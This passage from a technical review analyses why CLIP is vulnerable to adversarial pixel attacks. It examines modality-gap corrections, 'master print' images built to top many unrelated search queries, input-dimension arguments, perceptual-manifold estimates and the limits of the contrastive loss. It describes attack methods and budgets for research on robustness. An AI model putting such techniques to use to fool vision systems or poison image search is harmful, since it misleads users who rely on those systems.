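The strict version of the correction can leave very little of the gap vector usable. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 class prompts may vary in all 512 dimensions, so that no direction is at right angles to every difference between them. The supplement to *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* tests a looser version that ignores the directions in which the texts vary least. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by less than 1% and raised robustness to text noise by up to about 10%.

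On CIFAR-10, closing the gap also helped against noise drawn from three other distributions. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.025 in each entry, which gives a noise vector of length about 0.57 for a 512-entry embedding. Rewording a text would normally move its embedding far less.

In another test, Chowers and colleagues rounded every entry of the image and text embeddings, as engineers do to save memory, after dividing the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals. A typical entry is only about 0.04 in size, so even 100 intervals would leave most entries with two or three possible values. Rounding changed the nearest text much less often when they closed the gap first. This is their only test that changes the image embeddings, but rounding errors aren't chosen to produce a wrong label, as an attack is.

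They also tested new wording on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They replaced each correct answer with another acceptable one and drew new wrong answers at random from the whole dataset. Accuracy on these altered questions rose considerably as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original questions didn't change.

The theorem doesn't explain this gain. If a shift $s$ is at right angles to the differences between the original texts, it changes the comparison between two noisy texts only by $2s\cdot(e_2-e_1)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the changes to the two texts. Chowers and colleagues found that rewording moves texts almost entirely along directions in which texts already vary, so this product should be small. Their test also replaced the wrong answers with completely different ones, so it measures more than sensitivity to wording.

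### Why the correction cannot stop a pixel attack

A pixel attack moves the image embedding but not the text embeddings. In a three-dimensional example, the prompt for "dog" has the embedding (0.2, 0, 0.98), the prompt for "wolf" has (−0.2, 0, 0.98), and a photograph of a dog has (0.05, 0.98, 0.20). All three vectors have a length of about 1.

Adding (0, 0.98, −0.78) to both prompts closes the gap. This shift is at right angles to the difference between them, (0.4, 0, 0). We then disturb the model in two separate ways. Text noise moves "dog" by (0, −0.03, 0) and "wolf" by (0, 0.03, 0). A pixel attack changes the photograph's embedding to (−0.05, 0.98, 0.20). The table gives squared distances from the photograph to each prompt.

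| | Original prompts: dog / wolf | Label | Shifted prompts: dog / wolf | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 1.591 / 1.631 | dog | 0.023 / 0.063 | dog |
| Noise in the texts | 1.651 / 1.573 | wolf | 0.023 / 0.063 | dog |
| Attacked photograph | 1.631 / 1.591 | wolf | 0.063 / 0.023 | wolf |

The shift corrects the error that text noise caused, but it does not help with the attacked photograph, which is 0.04 closer to "wolf" before and after the shift.

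Chowers and colleagues prove the general rule to guarantee that the correction doesn't reduce accuracy. For any image embedding, including that of an attacked image, a shift at right angles to the differences between text embeddings changes the squared distance to every text by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the same. The attacker's gradients also stay the same, as they do when any vector is added to every prompt. Robust accuracy under pixel attack is therefore exactly the same with and without the strict correction. The looser version can change some labels, but its accuracy loss of less than 1% suggests that it changes few.

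Other ways of closing the gap change many more labels. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the image offset from the image embeddings alone, without making the offset perpendicular to the prompts. CLIP's prediction changed for 27% of images, and average accuracy over several datasets fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Shifting only the image embeddings can widen one class's margin over a competing class only by narrowing the competitor's, and it leaves the encoder just as sensitive to pixel changes. The shift might raise or lower robust accuracy a little, but Sharma and Saxena did not test it under attack.

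Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, varied the image embedding's position along the gap in a pixel attack on CLIP. They perturbed 350 photographs by up to 32/255, with as many as 7,500 steps per image, to match each to a randomly chosen ImageNet class. An attack that only raises similarity to the target text tends to pull the image embedding to the text side of the gap. Sawai and Zhou added a term to the objective that keeps the embedding on the image side.

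| Attack | CLIP chooses the target label | Captioner trained on MS-COCO | Captioner trained on web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target only | 100.0% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| With a term for a random direction | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| With a term for the gap direction | 100.0% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

The last two columns show how often the target class was among the ten classes closest to a caption generated from the embedding. Position along the gap clearly matters to the captioners, which are separate networks that take the whole embedding as input. It made no visible difference to zero-shot classification, as the cancellation argument would suggest. But 32/255 is such a large budget that nearly every attack succeeds, so a small effect can't show up. The same comparison at 1/255 or less would be more informative.

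### One image that matches many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest experimental link between the gap and an attack in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They searched for single images that match many captions better than genuine pictures do. An attacker who added such an image to a searchable collection could make it the top result for many unrelated queries.

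They adjusted the image to maximize its lowest similarity with any caption in a set. This prevents the search from settling on an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest poorly. They used three methods. The first starts from random pixels and follows the gradient. The second searches the inputs of an image generator by trial and error, which doesn't require access to CLIP's weights. The third uses PGD to alter an existing picture by up to 15/255.

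They first targeted the titles of ten famous artworks. The artworks themselves had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their titles. The image made from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, and the altered picture scored 0.45 to 0.49. In a test with 25 ImageNet classes, the image made from random pixels had a higher similarity to the class name than 99.92% of the validation photographs in those classes.

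Freiberger and colleagues then moved CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other, each by a quarter of the gap. They chose this amount to preserve as much of the model's ordinary accuracy as possible. The table shows the share of real photographs that each fooling image outscored.

| Method | Original CLIP | Same image, smaller gap | New image made for the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
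| Search without CLIP's weights | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| PGD on a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The middle column overstates the protection because those images were made to fool the original model. An attacker who knows about the correction would make a new image, as in the last column. That attack is still clearly weaker, though the figures come from only one fooling image per method and setting.

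The correction can work here because the attack ranks different images for the same caption. If the text embedding moves by $s$, the score of an image with embedding $z$ changes by $z\cdot s$, which differs between images. In zero-shot classification, the image is the same for every prompt, so $z\cdot s$ is also the same and cancels when the prompts' scores are compared.

The fooling images probably score well by matching what all text embeddings have in common. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that raising an image's average similarity to a set of captions is the same as moving its embedding toward the captions' average. In earlier measurements, the average similarity between class prompts was about 0.75 for ViT-L/14. At that value, an image embedding with a similarity of 0.63 to the average direction would score about 0.54 with every prompt. The gap keeps genuine photographs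 far from that direction, so fooling images can easily outscore them. Bringing image and text embeddings closer together reduces this advantage.

A fooling image exploits a different weakness than a small perturbation of a photograph does. It doesn't need to make any particular caption score higher than the others, but it has to be changed much more. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with PGD at 10/255 or less, while 2/255 is enough to reduce CLIP's classification accuracy to zero. At 15/255, the altered picture shows visible patterns, and its embedding has a similarity of only 0.29 with that of the original. The gap between the perturbation sizes the two attacks need suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes.

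### Papers that blame the gap

Chen and colleagues write that CLIP's vulnerability is "very likely to come from a modality gap". They cite the CLIPMasterPrints paper for this and use a similar attack, which raises one image's similarity to many captions at once. They don't change the gap and measure the effect, so their results show that such images exist but don't add evidence about the cause. The original finding was about fooling images and image search, but Chen and colleagues apply it to CLIP's vulnerability in general.

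*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* argues that the misalignment of images and texts is the central issue and that earlier defences overlooked it. Part of its evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which attacked images scatter and move away from the texts. Any successful attack has to move the embedding, so these plots can't show that the gap made the movement possible. The other evidence is the paper's defence, which raises ImageNet accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.1% to 50.0%. But the defence also averages over cropped, flipped and resized copies of each image, which can disrupt a perturbation whether or not there is a gap.

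Chowers and colleagues mention adversarial attacks among the weaknesses their theory is meant to help explain. But their proof and most of their experiments concern changes to the texts, and none of the experiments changes an image's pixels.

It isn't clear that a smaller gap is better, even for clean images. Liang and colleagues found that widening it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised EuroSAT accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Sharma and Saxena found that subtracting the image offset lowered classification accuracy by about two points, but subtracting each set's full average and rescaling raised it by about two and a half. Correction helped most clearly in searches where images and texts are ranked in the same list. An uncorrected model ranks everything of the query's own type first, so a text query almost never finds the matching picture.

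Researchers also dispute whether the gap makes CLIP's comparisons between two images unreliable. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, whose training also includes an objective for images alone. The two models had almost identical similarity distributions, both between images and between images and texts. Herzog and Wang conclude that the gap is normal and not a sign of badly placed image embeddings. They also note that earlier attempts to narrow it by shifting or fine-tuning tended to worsen performance.

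All these corrections act on embeddings from an already trained encoder, so they can't change how far an attack moves an image's embedding. A model trained to have a smaller gap might have a different encoder, and the cancellation argument wouldn't apply to it. No published experiment seems to have trained such a model and measured its robust accuracy under pixel attack.

The two models that Liang and colleagues trained on MS-COCO would be a good starting point for testing whether the gap affects robustness, because they used the same data and temperature but ended with gaps of 1.30 and 0.75. One could attack both at several small perturbation budgets and compare how far their image embeddings move and how often the nearest caption changes. Fine-tuning CLIP at a higher temperature would narrow the gap more, but temperature also affects what the encoder learns, so any gain in robustness would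 be harder to attribute to the gap.

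## The number of input dimensions

An attack on CLIP can change 150,528 pixel values at once, and many tiny changes can add up to a large movement of the image embedding. The same reasoning applies to every image network, and it can't explain why some encoders are far more robust than others with the same input size.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a simple classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. As with CLIP's margin, the best attack moves every value by the full ε, which changes the score by

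$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n .$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of input value $i$, $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The change in the score grows with $n$, even though the limit on the change to each value stays the same.

For CLIP, the gradient of the margin takes the place of the weights. By the earlier budget formula, an attack at 1/255 overturns a margin of 0.02 once the average absolute gradient exceeds about $3.4\times10^{-5}$. With a gradient of that size, moving one pixel value by one brightness step lowers the margin by about 0.00000013, while moving all of them in the right directions lowers it by 0.02.

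If the directions are random, about half of the changes raise the margin and half lower it. Their sum then typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, which here gives a change of about 0.00005. This is 388 times smaller than the change from the attack, so random changes would typically need a budget larger than the whole brightness range to match it.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images attacked at a budget of 0.25. Training on images with random noise added left the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

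Their explanation treats networks as nearly linear, but CLIP can't be nearly linear over the usual perturbation budgets. Random noise of up to 4/255 moves an embedding by an estimated 0.013 along any given direction. If the encoder were linear and its gradient entries followed a bell curve, an attack of the same size would move the embedding more than 500 times as far, or about 7. But CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so two of them can't be more than 2 apart.

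*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. Alternatively, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) suggests that class boundaries tilt to pass close to the data along directions in which natural images hardly vary. This would fit CLIP's sensitivity to fine patterns that appear only faintly in photographs.

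These objections count against the claim that linearity explains everything, but many small effects can also add up in a nonlinear network, because PGD can track the gradient as it changes by recomputing it at each step.

### Why the sum grows more slowly than the number of pixels

The formula $\varepsilon m n$ suggests that an image with four times as many pixels is four times as easy to attack. That would be true only if the average weight stayed the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that it doesn't. Engineers give a network random starting weights and make them smaller when a neuron has more inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. The typical weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total effect of an attack grows like

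$$\varepsilon\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\varepsilon\sqrt n .$$

This provably holds for deep networks too, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. In square images, $\sqrt n$ is proportional to the width, so going from 32 to 224 pixels across would make the attack seven times as strong.

The proof assumes independent random weights, which holds before training but not after. The proof also excludes residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. CLIP's vision transformers use them throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover CLIP even at the start of training.

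Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then checked whether the pattern holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure, with the same number of parameters, on each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and the networks on larger images were easier to fool. As they strengthened adversarial training, this dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

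Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could average each block and be exactly as robust as one that sees the small image. Ordinary training doesn't find that solution. An attacker can exploit the extra inputs, though suitable training can prevent this. In a second experiment, on ImageNet photographs, adversarial training even gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies.

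### Proofs from high-dimensional geometry

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces instead of in the weights. In many such spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't very small, a property called concentration of measure. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes the consequence for classifiers: if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a different region.

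*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task with two classes, points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, the trained network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gradient attacks still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

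They prove that if a classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 99% accuracy, this comes to 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. The bound needs errors to work with, however. When they gave a network suited to the task unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary, and no adversarial examples remained despite the 500 dimensions.

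Photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, so the result doesn't apply directly to CLIP. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies a related inequality to noisy copies of real images, where the distribution of the noise is known. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 per pixel value changes an image's label in 1% of draws, at least half of the noisy copies lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.018 of an error. Changing every value of a CLIP input by 1/255 moves it a distance of 1.52, over eighty times as far. So even rare errors under noise guarantee that many noisy copies are very close to an error, and CLIP's apparent stability under noise isn't evidence that the class boundaries are far away.

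Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images. With a misprint corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the theorem guarantees that a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $r$, with probability at least

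$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

$U$ is the highest value of the class's probability density. It equals 1 if the images are random pixels and rises as they are concentrated in a smaller part of the space. For random pixels and $r=1.52$, the fraction is about 0.00007, so nearly every image would be vulnerable. But at the same $r$, once $U$ exceeds about 14,000, the result no longer guarantees that any images are vulnerable.

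Real images far exceed that limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that image classes occupy by fitting a box around at least 30,000 altered copies of each class's pictures. For photographs of food at 96 by 96 pixels, their average result implies a $U$ of more than $e^{62{,}000}$. Their boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had barely more samples than dimensions, but no plausible correction would bring $U$ down to 14,000.

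The theorem is also weak for the attacks in this field, which limit the change to each pixel separately. For example, a classifier might check only whether a single pixel is brighter than one half. Changing all pixels by 1/255 changes its output only on images where that pixel is already within 1/255 of the threshold, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples nearly match their bound, so a better proof couldn't strengthen it much.

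Shafahi and colleagues don't regard dimension as the main cause. When they enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, ordinary classifiers became easier to fool. But they prove that the best possible classifier can tolerate the same change per pixel at every image size, and the results from their adversarially trained networks were consistent with this. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, which they attribute to the greater variety of the images.

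### Experiments that change the resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the closest thing to a resolution experiment on CLIP. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, trained a separate model for each size, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it. One model was a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small trained classifier on top. The others, including a ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the new task with no layers frozen.

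The table converts the reported mean squared change per pixel value to a typical change in brightness steps of 1/255. The values are for the perturbation size at which the attack succeeds on 90% of correctly classified images.

| Task and model | 64 pixels wide | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of food, CLIP | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Kinds of food, ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
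| Which AI model made the image, CLIP | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Which AI model made the image, ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Kinds of vegetable seed, CLIP | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Larger images were easier to attack in every row. If the $\sqrt n$ rule held exactly, the typical change would fall by a factor of 6.25 between the smallest and largest images, but for CLIP it fell by factors of 2.6 to 5.1.

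Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels for CLIP's encoder, so the CLIP rows don't isolate the effect of dimension. If the attack acted before resizing, a perturbation of a 64-pixel image reached CLIP as a coarse, low-frequency pattern, which moves CLIP's embeddings much less than a fine one does. If it acted after resizing, the attacker could change 150,528 values in every case, so the trend must come from the content of the pictures.

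In the same results, the CLIP model was the easiest of four architectures to fool without defences in nine of the twelve combinations of task and size. This is more informative than comparing two scores of zero at 4/255. But the other networks had adapted all their layers to the task, while CLIP's encoder was frozen, so the difference may have nothing to do with contrastive training. The difference also shrank or reversed at larger sizes for two of the three tasks.

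CLIP comes in versions with different input sizes. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, built two models that answer questions about pictures, one using CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels and the other using it at 336. The larger input has 2.25 times as many values, so by the $\sqrt n$ rule an attack should be 1.5 times as strong. But under a 100-step attack at 8/255, the model with the larger input did better on five of six tasks. On MS-COCO captioning, for example, it scored 12.5 and the other model scored 6.3.

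Both models scored above 115 on captioning clean images, so they had essentially failed under attack. Two versions of SigLIP, at 224 and 384 pixels, each beat the other on three tasks. A budget of 8/255 is too large to reveal a moderate difference between encoders, and the language model adds noise. Attacking CLIP's zero-shot classification at 224 and 336 pixels with budgets well below 1/255 would be a much better comparison, although the two encoders would still have different training histories.

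In adversarially trained networks, more pixels can help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) took networks trained at 224 pixels and tested them at other sizes without retraining. The best of them, a convolutional network, had these accuracies:

| | 192 pixels wide | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
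| Attacked at 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, but it also gives the network more detail to use. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the extra detail outweighs the attacker's advantage up to a certain image size. At 8/255, the attacker's advantage soon becomes the larger effect as the image grows.

The number of input dimensions can't explain why some versions of CLIP are fragile and others are robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) evaluated and attacked both kinds at 224 by 224 pixels. Adversarial training makes an encoder much more robust without reducing the number of input values, so it must change how strongly the encoder responds to them.

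### The images CLIP assigns to a concept

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that a different dimension matters, that of the network's perceptual manifold for a concept. This manifold is the set of all possible images that the network confidently assigns to the concept, including images no camera would produce. They argue that if the set extends widely in nearly every direction of pixel space, any image will be close to it, and an attacker will need only a small change to get there.

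For an ordinary classifier, the set contains every image to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. CLIP's probabilities depend on the list of prompts, so for CLIP they use cosine similarity instead:

$$\left\{x\in[0,1]^n:\ \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}\ge 0.6\right\},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders and $t$ is the prompt. This is a demanding threshold. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple cat prompt, and an image of random noise has about 0.25.

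To sample from the set, they start with an image of random pixels, follow the gradient that raises the probability or similarity, clip any pixel value that leaves the allowed range, and stop once the image passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times from different random images, then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

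$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for almost all the variance.

The second estimate uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set, the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The share of samples for which the ratio of the two distances exceeds $\mu$ should be $\mu^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension, so the median ratio is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,450. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

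| Set of images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, room and scene prompts | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Real photographs of those scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Real cat photographs, small images | 3,072 | 10 | 21 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

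Salvatore and colleagues also gave CLIP a string of random letters as a prompt. The dimension was the same as for "a photo of a bedroom", within measurement error. The samples for both prompts look like noise to a person.

CLIP isn't unusual in this respect. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels had a participation ratio above 130,000 for the same number of pixel values. These figures therefore don't show that contrastive training makes the problem worse.

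### The ellipsoid model and its two predictions

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replace the real set with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $n$ directions. They place its centre at random in the cube of possible images and ask how far it is from another random point. Each coordinate of the two points differs by 1/6 on average, after squaring. In the $n-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid reaches part or all of the way to the point. The expected squared distance is therefore about

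$$\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

For images with 3,072 values and radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a non-robust network's set, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with full dimension. Even 50 is far above the scale of an attack, since it corresponds to a typical change of 33 brightness steps per value and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8. The model shows why higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why the set comes as close as it does in real attacks.

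They used the model to predict that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and that those sets would lie farther from random images. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, ranging from an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 to some of the most robust available.

Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from a random image to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but closely followed the same pattern. For the most robust networks, samples from the lowest-dimensional sets began to look like horses, dogs and deer. The trends also appeared in a smaller test on ImageNet classifiers.

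The relation is looser than it appears from the averages. One network had 43% robust accuracy, although the participation ratio of its sets ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become fairly robust while some of its sets still spread over nearly all of pixel space, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires a dimension close to that of natural images.

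### What the dimension estimates measure

All 18 networks learned from labels, as did the ImageNet classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues measured the original CLIP but no robust version of it, so nobody knows whether the dimension of CLIP's sets falls when its robust accuracy rises.

The way they draw samples could also produce much of the result. Random pixels have the highest possible participation ratio. If an image of random pixels needs only a slight change to pass the threshold, the finished sample is still mostly noise, and the collection keeps the noise's high dimension. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the variances of their samples form a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of 0.083 that uniform random pixels have in every direction, which fits this explanation. Starting from photographs would probably have given a much lower participation ratio for the same network.

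If so, the two predictions are hardly independent. A network that needs only a small change to classify random noise as a cat will have a short distance to its cat set and a high participation ratio, because both come from the same short path.

The fixed probability threshold of 0.9 is also much harder to reach with a robust network. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are often at least 95% confident in their correct answers, while robust ones are typically 60 to 70% confident, so the search has to move each image further from the starting noise when the network is robust. Rescaling a network's scores would also change which images pass 0.9 without changing the network's robustness. CLIP's cosine threshold of 0.6 avoids this, but no ordinary photograph reaches it, so the measured set lies well outside the range of similarities that determine CLIP's labels.

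The comparison with people is also uneven. It counts every image the network would accept, but only photographs from a dataset for people. People would also recognize a cat in a drawing or under heavy noise, so the true human set must have a higher dimension than 20, though it surely doesn't include pure static.

Starting from almost any noise image, a gradient search can make CLIP's embedding match a chosen text twice as well as a real photograph does, even if the text is gibberish. This may be a consequence of local instability rather than its cause. If small pixel changes move the embedding a long way, a search will reach any concept quickly from any starting point, and the set of images matching each concept will appear to fill the input space. Adversarial training reduces the instability directly, so on this explanation the measured dimension of those sets would fall as a side effect.

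One could separate the two explanations by training a network to reject noise images without showing it any perturbed photographs. If the network's sets shrank but attacks on photographs worked as well as before, the high dimension would be a symptom of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

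## What contrastive training rewards and what it leaves free

CLIP's training loss does not penalize an encoder for changing its output sharply when an image changes slightly. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels have no such penalty either, so this may help explain why CLIP is fragile, but not why it would be more fragile than those classifiers. Some researchers argue that contrastive training adds a weakness of its own, but most of their evidence comes from networks trained only on images, and other studies contradict it.

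### What the loss measures

CLIP's loss compares the similarities between images and captions within a batch. A small example by Chowers and colleagues shows that the loss and its gradient nearly vanish once each image is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others, even if a modality gap remains, meaning that image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions. On web data the loss never gets that low, because some captions fit several images in a batch. The remaining loss still measures how the pairs rank, not how steeply the encoder's output changes around an image.

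Very different encoders can therefore have the same loss. Image-only contrastive training gives two altered copies of a picture similar embeddings and spreads different pictures apart. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) proves that an encoder can minimize this loss while scattering the members of each class at random, so that no useful classifier could be built on its embeddings. Trained networks do separate the classes, so the outcome must also depend on other things, such as the architecture and how the copies are altered.

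The loss is also blind to everything between the training images. CLIP's training only ever evaluates the encoder on the photographs in its dataset and random crops of them. A penalty for local instability would need a quantity such as

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert ,$$

the largest embedding movement that any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can cause. Finding it means attacking every training image, which is roughly what adversarial training does.

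Image-only methods such as SimCLR come a little closer, because their loss directly compares two versions of the same image. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP and SigLIP compare images only with texts, while a variant called SLIP adds SimCLR's image-to-image term. But that term trains the model on random alterations rather than the most damaging one. In the earlier test by Yue and colleagues, SimCLR's accuracy still fell to zero under attack.

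### An unstable encoder with almost no loss

Suppose CLIP has only two training pairs, a photo of a dog and a photo of a bicycle with their captions, and its embeddings are points on a circle. The dog caption lies at 0 degrees and the bicycle caption at 90 degrees. For an image with pixel values $x_i$, the encoder outputs the angle

$$\theta(x)=h(x)+c\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528}s_i x_i .$$

The first part, $h(x)$, is 0 degrees for the dog photo and images close to it, and 90 degrees for the bicycle photo and images close to it. The second part multiplies each pixel value by +1 or −1, following a fixed fine pattern $s$, and adds the results. Neither photo contains the pattern, so this sum is zero for both. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the pattern affects the encoder's output.

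| | $c=0$ | $c=0.08$ degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a temperature of 0.01 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| Typical turn under random noise of up to 1/255 | 0° | 0.07° |
| Turn under an attack at 1/255 | 0° | 47° |

The label changes at 45 degrees, so changing each pixel value by one brightness step is enough to make the second encoder label the dog a bicycle, though random noise barely affects that encoder. Both encoders have the same loss because the loss doesn't depend on $c$, so training would leave $c$ wherever it started. Adding random noise to the training images would hardly help, because the noise causes a turn of only 0.07 degrees, which leaves the loss practically at zero.

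The example shows only that the loss permits a steep slope; training may not produce one. In practice, engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each step and would gradually reduce $c$. But weight decay also shrinks useful weights, and it doesn't specifically target the directions an attacker can exploit.

The example doesn't depend on captions. If the two text embeddings are used as the class vectors of an ordinary dog-or-bicycle classifier, the cross-entropy loss has the same value and leaves $c$ just as free. Any argument that CLIP's training makes an encoder more fragile than supervised training would must therefore rest on a difference between the two losses.

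### False negatives and uniform spreading

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, propose such a difference. Image-only contrastive training has no labels, so it treats every other image in the batch as a mismatch, including images of the same class, which are called false negatives. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, the loss would push a photo of a frog away from about 25 other photos of frogs.

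They build on a 2020 result by Wang and Isola. With very many images in a batch, the loss becomes, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\Big[e^{\,f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big],$$

where $x^+$ is an altered copy of image $x$ and $x^-$ is a different image. The first term pulls the copies together. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Supervised contrastive training, which uses labels to pull all images of a class together, spreads out the classes instead of the individual images.

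Gupta and colleagues conclude that when contrastive training uses no labels, each class covers a larger region, more images lie near a boundary, and smaller perturbations can move them across. For CIFAR-10, they divided the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 with supervised contrastive training and 1.19 without labels.

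Their derivation is less rigorous than this measurement because it treats shares of the sphere's surface as distances, which greatly exaggerates the effect in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a class has 5,000 times as much surface as a single image. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, that corresponds to only about 1.07 times the distance.

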